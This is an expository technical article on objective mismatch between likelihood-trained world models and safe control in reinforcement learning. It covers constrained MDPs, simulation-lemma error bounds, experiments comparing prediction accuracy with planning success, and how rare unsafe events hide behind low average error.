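# Objective mismatch between likelihood-trained world models and safe control

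## What is a likelihood-trained world model, and what does safe control ask of it?

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Given a wheeled robot's position and speed and a motor command, it returns the position and speed a moment later, or a probability distribution over them. Researchers build such models to test actions in simulation before a machine tries them in the world. They usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, tuning it to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. But they then use it to choose actions that earn a high score and, in safe control, keep some measure of harm below a limit. Better prediction does not necessarily bring better control, a problem that *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named "objective mismatch".

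The phrase "world model" has since spread to other things. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count six kinds of object under the label, including video generators. Their broad definition covers any model that predicts or generates future states. Control needs a world model in their narrow sense, which must predict what would happen if the agent took certain actions and how good the result would be.

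### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from rewards, describes its problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

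R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) goes by the name of effective horizon, since it indicates roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The usual goal is the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

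The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards under a fixed policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

in which a comes from the policy and s′ from p. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, averaged over the possibilities. Put a learned model in place of p, and the same equation gives the value that the policy would have if the model were right.

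### Adding a cost and a budget

Safe control adds a second signal. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function C(s, a) and a budget d. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot stands in a forbidden zone and 0 elsewhere. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_C(π) for that of costs. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

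Cost has its own value function, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines by putting C where R stood. A common way to solve the problem is to give cost a price. The Lagrangian form is

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that the algorithm raises while the policy is over budget and lowers when it is under. For any fixed λ, and equal discounting of both signals, this is an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this fit with standard methods as a reason for the popularity of expected-cost constraints. There is also old theory behind it. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach and a related linear program, and found no duality gap: the priced problem and the constrained one share the same optimal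 value, under suitable conditions.

The budget, however, limits only the average cost. For example, if γ = 0.99, d = 1 and each step in the forbidden zone costs 1, a run spent entirely in the zone has a discounted cost of 100. A policy that does this in 1 run of every 100, and otherwise stays out of the zone, has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is within budget. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a bad run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as P(total cost > ℓ) ≤ ε, and with ℓ = 1 and ε = 0.5% the same policy fails. A hard constraint requires the total cost, or in stricter versions the cost of every step, to stay within its limit with probability 1.

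The formulations overlap. The probability that a run enters an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per run keeps that probability at or below 5%. Wachi and colleagues describe this inequality as a conservative stand-in for a chance constraint. A budget of one unsafe step guarantees nothing, since the bound is then 100%. Another stand-in is CVaR, the average cost of the worst ε share of runs. A policy that keeps CVaR within the limit also meets the chance constraint, but some policies that meet the chance constraint exceed the CVaR limit.

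Most of the literature uses expected cost because it is much easier to handle. Under mild conditions, an optimal policy then needs only the current state. A chance constraint depends on the whole run, so *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy also depend on features of the trajectory so far.

### The model-based loop

Model-free methods learn a policy directly from real experience and tend to need a great deal of it. Model-based methods fit a model p_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and let simulated experience do part of the work. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic algorithm as a loop:

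1. Act in the real environment and add the new transitions to the dataset.
2. Refit the model to the dataset.
3. Improve the policy with the help of the model, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is often model-predictive control. At every time step, a planner searches over short action sequences, using the model to predict where each one leads. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then searches again from the new state. One popular search, the cross-entropy method, samples many sequences, keeps the best few and samples the next batch around those. To respect a constraint, the planner discards every sequence whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold, as *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes.

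The alternative is to train a policy on simulated runs. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. It rolls the policy out inside a video-prediction model, estimates task reward and safety cost separately, and enforces the safety constraint with a Lagrangian term. Whether the system uses a planner or a trained policy, the safety check is a calculation inside the model, so a plan passes if the model wrongly predicts that its safety cost is low.

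Here are the two optimisation problems in the loop, with hats on the quantities that come from the model:

- **Training:** choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a), summed over the logged transitions.
- **Control:** choose π to maximise Ĵ_R(π), subject to Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d.

R, C and d appear in the control problem but not in the training problem. Some systems also learn R and C from data, but they do so with a separate regression that doesn't change the transition loss. Every logged transition has equal weight in the log-likelihood sum. If the model is Gaussian with mean f_θ(s, a) and fixed variance σ², each term equals −‖s′ − f_θ(s, a)‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so maximum likelihood is least squares. A centimetre of error in the robot's predicted position therefore adds the same amount to the loss on an open floor as at the edge of the forbidden zone.

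This separation is deliberate. A model fitted without reference to any reward is not tied to a task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents this as a main attraction of world models, because the same dynamics model can still be used when the goal changes.

### Why likelihood looked sufficient

The formal case for likelihood rests on a family of results known as the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002. These results bound the error in a policy's value by the error in the model. Wei and colleagues quote a version from Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*:

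|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ A √ε_m + 2A √ε_π, where A = √2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)².

On the left is the gap between the return that policy π appears to have in the model and the return it really has. R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward. The term ε_m bounds the model's average error over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. Its unit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when they agree. The term ε_π bounds how far π departs from the data-collecting policy, in the same unit, at the state where they differ most. (The original lemma lacks the γ in the numerator, a difference of 1% at γ = 0.99.)

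Maximising expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising this average KL divergence, because the two differ only in sign and by a term that does not depend on θ. Likelihood training therefore reduces ε_m directly. The proof's only assumption about the reward is that it is bounded, so the inequality also holds for cost. If the model fits well and the policy stays close to the data, the estimates of both reward and cost should be sound.

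The problem is that A is large. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 and A is about 14,000 R_max. The table assumes the most favourable case, ε_π = 0. Its middle column expresses ε_m as the equivalent error in the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian prediction, as a fraction of the noise's standard deviation σ.

| Model error ε_m | Equivalent error in the predicted mean | Bound on the error in return |
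|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 σ | 1,400 R_max |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 σ | 140 R_max |
| 0.000001 | 0.0014 σ | 14 R_max |
| 0.000000005 | 0.0001 σ | 1 R_max |

No return can exceed 100 R_max in size, so two returns differ by at most 200 R_max. Most laboratories would consider a model good if its predictions were off by a seventh of the noise, but the error bound guaranteed for that model is seven times the 200 R_max limit that holds for any model. The last row applies to the robot with a budget of d = 1. Certifying the robot's cost to within one unit would require the model's mean prediction to be accurate to one ten-thousandth of the noise.

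Letting the policy move away from the data makes matters worse because the coefficient on √ε_π is twice as large. A divergence of 0.01 adds another 2,800 R_max. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping this term small also conflicts with the usual goal of improving on the old policy quickly.

Some of this weakness is slack in the mathematics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a version that no one can improve for the error measure it uses. They suppose that in every state the model misplaces at most a share x of the next-state probability, with rewards known exactly and lying between 0 and 1. The error in value is then at most

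1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − x)).

With γ = 0.99 and x = 1%, this gives 49.7 out of a possible 100, where the classic lemma gives 99. Lobel and Parr also built an example that reaches the limit. The real environment has two states that the agent never leaves, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with none. The model is correct except that it gives the agent a 1% chance per step of moving from the rewarding state to the other. The true value of the rewarding state is 100, and the model's estimate is about 50. The model's KL error in that state is about 0.01, the first row of the table, so the bound of 1,400 is far too pessimistic for this example. But the estimate is still off by half the total because of a one-step error that few validation tests would flag. If the 1 per step is a cost instead of a reward, the model's estimate is about half the true cost.

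The squared horizon comes partly from fitting the model one step at a time. Xu and colleagues proved that the model-error term grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if the model is trained adversarially, against a classifier trained to distinguish simulated transitions from real ones. The policy term still grows with the square of the horizon. They measure model error over the whole distribution of transitions that the policy generates in the model, so their measure already includes some of the compounding that one-step error leaves out.

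A planner also has to choose among policies, and evaluation error then affects reward and cost differently. For reward, Lobel and Parr show that acting on the policy the model ranks highest loses at most twice the evaluation error. For cost, a policy with predicted cost d may have a true cost as high as d plus the whole bound. To guarantee safety, a planner would have to subtract the bound from the budget before planning, which would leave nothing with d = 1 and the numbers above.

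### When the two objectives agree

There is no mismatch if the model class contains the true dynamics and the data are unlimited and cover every state and action that a candidate policy might reach. Maximum likelihood then recovers p on those states and actions, so every candidate policy has the same return and the same cost in the model as in reality. The reward, cost and budget can change without refitting the model. Lambert and colleagues trace the standard recipe to system identification, the engineering practice of fitting a model to a machine's measured responses, which made similar assumptions: experiments that cover the whole state-action space, virtually infinite data, and a model that holds globally.

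Model-based reinforcement learning is attractive because it needs little data, but it gathers that data mostly on the way to the goal. Its models are also often too simple for the environment, in which case, as Wei and colleagues note, the error may not fall to zero even with infinite data. Training by likelihood leaves the remaining error in states where data are sparse or where a correct fit would reduce accuracy in more common states. Safety constraints make data coverage worse. Latyshev and colleagues point out that an agent must visit potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but cannot avoid all such states without already knowing where they are.

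Lambert and colleagues introduced the term objective mismatch in this setting. It describes training on one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, objective will improve too. In their simulated tasks, likelihood did not always correlate with reward. Yu and colleagues argue that the field has since repeated the mistake by scoring generative world models on image quality.

Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers that propose remedies into four families. Distribution correction adjusts for the difference between the training data and the situations the current policy encounters in the real environment. Control-as-inference derives the objectives for both the model and the policy from a single probabilistic inference problem. Value equivalence requires only that the model produce the right value estimates. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the trainable program,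 so the model can be trained directly on the final objective. These methods are designed mainly to improve return, so how each affects a cost constraint remains an open question.

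## Does better one-step prediction bring better control?

Better one-step prediction usually improves control while the model is poor. Once a model predicts fairly well, further gains in accuracy have brought small improvements in control in some experiments, no improvement in others, and worse control in a few. Most of the experiments track one-step error, the error in predicting the next state from a true state, averaged over held-out data. Others track the log-likelihood of the held-out data.

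### The first measurements

In 2020, Lambert and colleagues tested whether better one-step prediction improves control by training many models and using each with the same kind of planner to control a simulated machine. They used PETS, a 2018 algorithm in which neural networks predict a probability distribution over the next state and a cross-entropy-method planner searches 25 or 30 steps ahead. In cartpole, the easier of their two tasks, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the best controllers earn a reward of about 180. In half-cheetah, the harder task, a two-legged figure has to run, and expert controllers earn more than 10,000.

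They gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models and averaged each model's reward over ten trials. They also computed each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of validation data: expert runs, runs PETS made while learning, and points spread over the whole space of states and actions. The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward. A value of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

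| Validation data | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs made while learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state-action space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation coefficient, 0.59, accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward, assuming a linear relation. In cartpole, the correlation weakens as the validation data spread away from a good controller's path, which is consistent with the idea that accuracy matters mainly in the states the planner visits. The half-cheetah results fit this idea less well, since the expert data gave almost no correlation. However, a single coefficient is a poor summary of that plot because the rewards form two clusters. Lambert and colleagues connect these clusters with a failure in early trials from which the simulated cheetah could not recover.

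The correlation can also be weak because nearly all the models in a sample are good enough for the task, so the differences in reward between them are mostly luck. A really bad model would still fail.

Some of the weakness came from how the team computed the likelihood. They first scored small batches of shuffled transitions, in which one outlier can dominate. When they scored unbroken stretches of a trajectory instead, the half-cheetah coefficient for runs made while learning rose from 0.49 to 0.63. (Their appendix gives 0.49 for the plot that the main text labels 0.46.) Larger shuffled batches raised it only to 0.54. In cartpole the change was slight, from 0.34 to 0.36.

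In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cartpole models of each of four types on the grid data and tested the controller after every epoch, or pass through the data. For the probabilistic models, reward peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the lowest validation loss. Reward eventually fell, although the validation loss was still improving slowly at epoch 500. The usual practice of keeping the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have missed the model that earned the most reward. The cartpole controller also improved more slowly when they added thousands of irrelevant, random transitions to the training set.

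### A bad model with a good score

The team then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled poorly. They started from a trained cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and used the search algorithm CMA-ES to adjust only the last layer of the network, which holds about 1% of the parameters. They set the search to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The original and altered models produced similar action plans except at one peak, 25 steps into the run.

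This experiment shows that high likelihood does not guarantee good control. Both models would have passed any validation-likelihood test that the original passed, yet one earned little more than half the reward of the other. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such models. CMA-ES used the reward to find the harmful parameters, whereas ordinary training uses only the likelihood, which does not direct it toward them.

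Lambert and colleagues also found that some of their normally trained models had similar likelihoods but extremely different rewards. They compared the models' plans but could not see why the rewards differed. Wei and colleagues note that policy optimisation can exploit a model's inaccuracies. Even in ordinary use, a planner searches for high predicted reward, which favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. It may therefore find errors that nobody deliberately introduced.

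The 2020 study used two simulated tasks and one algorithm, and ran its epoch-by-epoch test only on cartpole. As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory.

### What would a perfect model add?

If prediction error holds control back, a perfect model should do much better than a learned one. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison for a family of methods called value expansion. These methods learn a value function from real experience and use the model to look a few steps further ahead. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the estimate for a look-ahead of H steps is

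r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H),

where the model supplies the simulated steps and V is the learned value function.

The experiments ran the algorithms with either a learned model, which was an ensemble of neural networks similar to the one in PETS, or the environment's own simulator, which makes no errors. They covered five tasks, including half-cheetah, with nine random seeds (repeat runs that differ only by chance) and look-aheads of 0 to 30 steps. In most cases, the learning curves for the learned model and the perfect simulator were almost the same. Performance generally peaked at a look-ahead of about five steps. Longer look-aheads did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it, even with the perfect simulator. Retrace, a model-free method that builds similar estimates from stored real trajectories, did nearly as well. A follow-up, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion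 Methods* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

This result weakens the case for both more accurate models and the proposed remedies. If a perfect model barely raises reward on these tasks, we shouldn't expect a model trained with a better-designed loss to raise it much either, at least in this family of methods. Palenicek and colleagues caution that poor models can still harm learning, and that their finding concerns the small errors that remain in current models. They also left out methods that treat simulated transitions like real ones, because a perfect model obviously helps those.

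### Latent world models in 2026

The models described so far predict a short list of physical quantities, such as joint angles. Many newer models work from camera images. A latent world model compresses each image into a vector, called a latent, and then predicts the next latent instead of the next image. One such model is LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in 2026. Its planner receives an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent is close to the goal's latent. Experimenters score it by the share of goals it reaches.

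The encoder in such a model produces both the inputs and the targets for prediction, so it could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to nearly the same vector. LeWorldModel avoids this collapse with a regulariser, an extra training term that keeps the latents spread out. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across four tasks, removing the regulariser cut prediction error by four orders of magnitude and lowered planning success on every task. Nobody would deploy a collapsed model, but the result shows that raw prediction losses should not be compared between latent models.

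In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where a point agent moves around two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three models: an early attempt, the weights released by Maes and colleagues, and a later model with several data pipeline mistakes corrected. The table shows each model's one-step error divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves, so a value below 1 is better than that baseline. Near goals are 25 frames ahead in a recorded episode, and distant goals are 100 frames ahead. Each percentage comes from 50 episodes.

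| Model | One-step error | Near goals | Distant goals, 50 steps allowed | Distant goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

One-step error ranks the models correctly on control for near goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model, the early attempt, is by far the best. With 50 steps allowed, the released weights failed on 23 episodes that the early attempt had solved and solved only 2 that it had not. The two more accurate models travelled too far. They finished on average 123 and 117 units from the goal, in an arena about 192 units across, compared with 111 for random actions and 41 for the early attempt. Extra time helped the early attempt a great deal and the others very little.

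Singh suggests that an accurate model may push the planner toward near-maximal actions, which the planner does not penalize until the end of the planning horizon, but did not test this. Differences in setup could also explain the result. The early attempt predicted from one frame, while the other two used three, and its learning rate and other settings also differed. Three models, each trained once, are not enough to separate these causes. Still, the distant-goal figures show that picking the model with the lowest one-step error would have been a bad choice here.

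The ranking of the models for near goals is tentative, because the corrected model's lead over each of the others just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Singh's measurements of validation loss were also wrong for a time, because a normalisation layer with stale statistics inflated them by a factor of up to 300. Choosing a model by that loss would have selected the epoch with the best-calibrated statistics, regardless of how good its predictions were.

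### One model followed through extra training

In October, Cheung and He (2026) ran a more controlled test in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained released LeWorldModel checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for five more epochs and measured prediction and planning during training, rather than comparing unrelated models.

To get errors in physical units, they trained a small decoder network to read the true physical state from the latents of real images, then froze it and applied it to the latents that the model predicted. The decoder makes mistakes of its own, so they also measured its error on the latent of the real next image. The difference between the two errors is the part that the predictor adds. On OGBench-Cube, a task with a robot handling a cube, the predictor accounted for only 0.3% of the measured error, so the measure has little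 power there and the results for that task deserve little weight.

The most detailed results come from PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block across a flat workspace. The figures are averages over three training seeds. "Sparse-data starts" are test runs in which the block starts in a region the training data rarely cover.

| Extra epochs | One-step error (thousandths) | Success, all starts | Success, sparse-data starts |
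|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut one-step prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points. After that, the error kept falling in every training run, but the success rate stayed the same. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. It would be clearly negative if lower error brought more success. Including the starting checkpoint changes the correlation to −0.88, but that figure comes from the large change during the first epoch, and Cheung and He do not rely on it.

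Success of 94% may leave little room for improvement, so Cheung and He looked at the sparse-data starts separately. Success there began at 80%, jumped in the first epoch and then stopped improving too. They also raised the share of rare block positions in the training sample from 27% to 44%. Success from the sparse-data starts rose by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +6.0.

The plateau is less certain than the correlation of −0.010 suggests. The error fell only about a quarter as much between epochs 1 and 5 as it did in the first epoch. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error, it would have gained about 1.1 points, which is too small a change to detect with 50 test trajectories. The sparse-data group is even smaller, and its apparent decline of 1.7 points after the first epoch amounts to two trajectories out of 120. The PushT results are compatible with either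 a true plateau or a continued slow gain.

TwoRoom is a much stronger test because the error fell much further. Continued training cut it by 93%, yet planning success changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. Success had room to rise, since the original model reached between 82% and 88% of its goals, depending on the planning seed. A given percentage cut in error does not correspond to a fixed change in planning success. On PushT, a smaller cut of 40% came with a gain of 4.9 points, the only change in success whose interval excluded zero.

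Cheung and He also measured how much the planning scores of an unchanged model vary across planning seeds. On OGBench-Cube, scores ranged from 58% to 84%, a spread of 26 points. The spread was 12 points on PushT and 6 on TwoRoom. A comparison based on one seed could easily show a ten-point improvement that does not exist, or miss a real one. They averaged over three training seeds and three planning seeds, which reduces this noise, but their evidence comes from only one planner and one small architecture with 15 million parameters.

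### When more training made control worse

In one case on PushT, Min and colleagues kept the LeWorldModel encoder fixed and trained only the predictor further, on squared error. Success fell by 6.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 12.0. Cheung and He saw the opposite on the same task, although the two teams trained different parts of the model on different data.

The analysis by Min and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. A planner compares the outcomes of different action sequences from the same starting state, so it depends heavily on the predicted differences between them. When the direction of an action's effect is uncertain, the model can reduce its squared error by predicting a smaller change, just as a forecaster who cannot tell whether a price will rise or fall minimizes expected squared error by predicting no change. In the PushT experiment, the extra training shrank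 the predicted differences over 20 model steps from 71% to 25% of their true size, but did not measurably improve their direction. The error in the predicted differences fell, but the planner had smaller differences with which to compare action sequences. Min and colleagues did not prove that the shrinkage caused the drop in success.

They also asked which part of the prediction error would be most useful to fix. For each starting state, they split the error into a part common to all candidate action sequences and a part that varies between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, removing only the varying part improved the planner's ranking of the candidates more than removing only the common part did, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, removing the common part worked better on two tasks,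 so neither part is always the better one to fix first. Training objectives aimed at the varying part improved some offline measures. On Reacher, a jointed-arm task, one of them cut the error by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5.

### Where accuracy does go with success

The best recent evidence in favour of accuracy is *ε-WM* (2026), which compares eleven models on a control task with joint failures, using the same planning method for all of them. More accurate models tended to achieve higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and the most accurate model achieved the highest. With only eleven models, the correlation is uncertain (roughly 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation), but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy is irrelevant. However, it concerns error over several predicted steps, which is closer to what a planner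 uses than one-step error. The gain that Lambert and colleagues got from scoring trajectories instead of shuffled transitions also suggests that error over several steps is more relevant to control.

Cheung and He provide further support. Before any extra training, their PushT model had larger one-step errors where data were sparse, and its success rate at reaching goals was about 18 points lower there. Some of that gap may arise because the sparse regions lie near the edges of the workspace, where pushing a block may be harder.

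Scores for image-like predictions correlate less closely with success. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests models that predict touch-sensor readings while a robot arm inserts a plug. The model with the best predictions succeeded every time, but the second-best, with a similarity score of 0.456, never succeeded, while the third, with a score of 0.278, succeeded in 70% of attempts. On a second task, lifting a bottle, all three failed. *World-in-World* (2025) finds that visual quality alone does not guarantee success and that controllability, how well the predicted scene follows the agent's actions, matters more. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) finds that total error is also only weakly related to planning success, with a rank correlation of −0.25 across 55 gridworld models.

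### The shape of the relation

In these measurements, control improves with one-step prediction accuracy while predictions are poor, then levels off. Beyond that point, the variation in control between models with similar accuracy is often larger than the remaining gain from better prediction. Where control levels off depends on the task, the planner and how far ahead the goal lies, and for Singh's distant goals, further gains in accuracy may even make control worse. One-step error can therefore help rule out bad models, but it doesn't reliably show which of the good ones will control best.

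A plausible reason for the flattening is that a planner that only maximises reward just needs to rank its options correctly. Once the model's errors are smaller than the gap between the best plan and the others, more accuracy doesn't change the choice. For example, a planner whose model underestimates every plan's reward by 20% still picks the best plan.

That reasoning does not apply to a cost budget. If a model underestimates every plan's cost by 20%, it still ranks the plans correctly by cost, but the planner will accept plans that exceed the budget by up to 25%. These experiments scored reward or goals reached and did not record constraint costs, so an agent that crossed a forbidden zone on its way to the goal would count as a success.

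## Why can a low average error hide a constraint violation?

Suppose a car learns to predict its stopping distance from logged braking runs, all at the same speed. In 98% of the runs the road was dry and the car stopped in 20 m. In the other 2% it was wet and the car needed 40 m. The doubling is realistic, since *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in Britain's Highway Code says that stopping distances in wet weather are at least double those on dry roads. As the car approaches an obstacle, its planner evaluates a plan to hold speed until the obstacle is 30 m ahead and then brake. It accepts the plan if the predicted stopping distance is under 30 m, and otherwise slows the car earlier.

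| | Dry road (98%) | Wet road (2%) | Mean squared error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 20 m | 40 m | – | – |
| Model A | 20 m | 25 m | 4.5 | On every wet road |
| Model B | 23 m | 40 m | 8.82 | Never |

Model A's mean squared error is 0.02 × 15² = 4.5, and model B's is 0.98 × 3² = 8.82. Model A therefore has the higher likelihood under fixed Gaussian noise, even though a controller using it hits the obstacle on every wet road. Model B is wrong on 98% of runs, but its 3 m error doesn't change any decision because 23 m is still less than 30 m.

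A low enough average error would rule out the collision, but the threshold falls as wet roads become rarer in the data. A model that predicts less than 30 m on wet roads must be wrong by more than 10 m there, so if a share p of the runs are wet, its mean squared error must exceed 100p m². If 2% of runs are wet, any model with a mean squared error below 2 m² is safe. If one run in 10,000 is wet, an unsafe model can have a mean squared error barely above 0.01 m², a root-mean-square error of about 10 cm.

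Suppose the car has no sensor that distinguishes wet roads from dry ones, so the model must predict a constant. The constant with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 40 = 20.4 m. This likelihood optimum is itself unsafe, and more data or longer training would only bring the model closer to it. A constant of 30 m would have a mean squared error of 100, compared with 7.84 for the mean. The mean stays below 30 m until half of the logged runs are wet.

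A model that predicts a probability distribution can do better if the distribution has the right shape. A Gaussian fitted to these runs has a mean of 20.4 m and a standard deviation of 2.8 m. It puts the probability that the car needs more than 30 m at about 0.03%, but the true figure is 2%. A distribution with two peaks could match the data exactly, and a planner with a collision limit of 1% would then reject the plan. In weather forecasting, several studies had found that AI models forecast record-breaking extremes less well than physics-based models, but those studies compared single-value forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested AI models that forecast whole distributions, which beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat extremes, including records.

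### Common states dominate the average

Model A scores well because the loss weights each state by how often it appears in the log. Held-out data have the same imbalance. A validation set of 100 runs has a 13% chance of containing no wet roads, in which case model A's error would be zero.

Rarity also makes learning noisier. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider training data in which only a share ρ of samples are safety-critical and the other samples' contributions to the training gradient average out to zero. These ordinary samples still add noise. If their individual contributions are as large as those of the critical samples, a gradient estimate that includes them has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that leaves them out. For the wet roads, the variance is at least 50 times as large. For dangerous behaviour by other drivers, Liu and Feng suggest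 a ρ of around one in a million. They add that training only on crashes would not solve the problem, because the model also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash.

The imbalance appears in large models too. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter video world model on 200 simulated control tasks. The 20 tasks with the most data supply 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. The model's errors were concentrated in rarely visited regions, where its predicted videos still looked plausible.

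Hansen and Wang then trained the model further, drawing samples evenly across tasks instead of frames. They measured the factor by which prediction error grew when they shuffled the actions, since a model that ignores actions is useless for planning. This factor rose by 0.27 when the dynamics part of the model was trained with even sampling, and by 0.02 when only the image encoder and decoder were. However, sampling evenly across tasks does not make dangerous states more common within a task, and Hansen and Wang did not measure constraint costs.

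In the extreme case, the unsafe event never appears in the data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the model then predicts zero cost for both the safe action and the unsafe one. Real episodes keep exceeding the cost budget, so the algorithm keeps raising λ, the multiplier on predicted cost. Because the predicted cost is zero, the penalty is also zero, and the policy remains unsafe however high λ goes. Giving unsafe transitions extra weight in the loss, which *SafeDreamer* (2023) found might help reduce cost, only works if the data contains some.

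### A limited model fits the common case

A separate problem is that the model had only one adjustable number, and the loss was lowest when that number was 20.4 m, which fitted dry roads.

In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of limited model capacity in a problem with two states and two actions. They computed every quantity exactly instead of sampling, and their likelihood loss weighted all state-action pairs equally, so neither scarce data nor uneven logging could cause a mismatch. They limited the model's capacity by capping the size of its parameter vector. Under a tight cap, the maximum-likelihood model led to lower returns than a model trained directly to maximise return. The likelihood model used its limited capacity to match next states and rewards, whether or not they affected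 the choice of action.

A larger network reduces this problem but cannot make up for a missing sensor. Hansen and Wang argue that the errors of modern world models come mainly from gaps in the data rather than the architecture. Their evidence about data is good, but they studied only one model size, so their results cannot show how much a larger model would help.

### Near a limit, small errors change the decision

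Squared error is symmetric, so it penalises a prediction of 25 m for a wet road as much as one of 55 m, although the first causes a collision and the second only makes the car slow down more than necessary. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its consequences. Predicting 5 m for dry roads would add 220 to the mean squared error without changing any decision, but predicting 29 m when the true distance was 31 m would cause a collision.

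Liu and Feng describe the same asymmetry in predicting other road users. Overestimating the probability of dangerous behaviour makes a self-driving car too cautious, while underestimating it can lead to unexpected failures. When the true probability is one in a million, a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one.

If safety makes a plan slower or more expensive, the optimal plan usually sits exactly on the safety limit, where even small errors can cause large violations. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski demonstrate this with PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The computed optimum meets one constraint with no slack. When they randomly changed the uncertain coefficients in that constraint by up to 0.1%, the solution violated it half the time. The average violation, counting cases without one as zero, was 125% of the required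 value.

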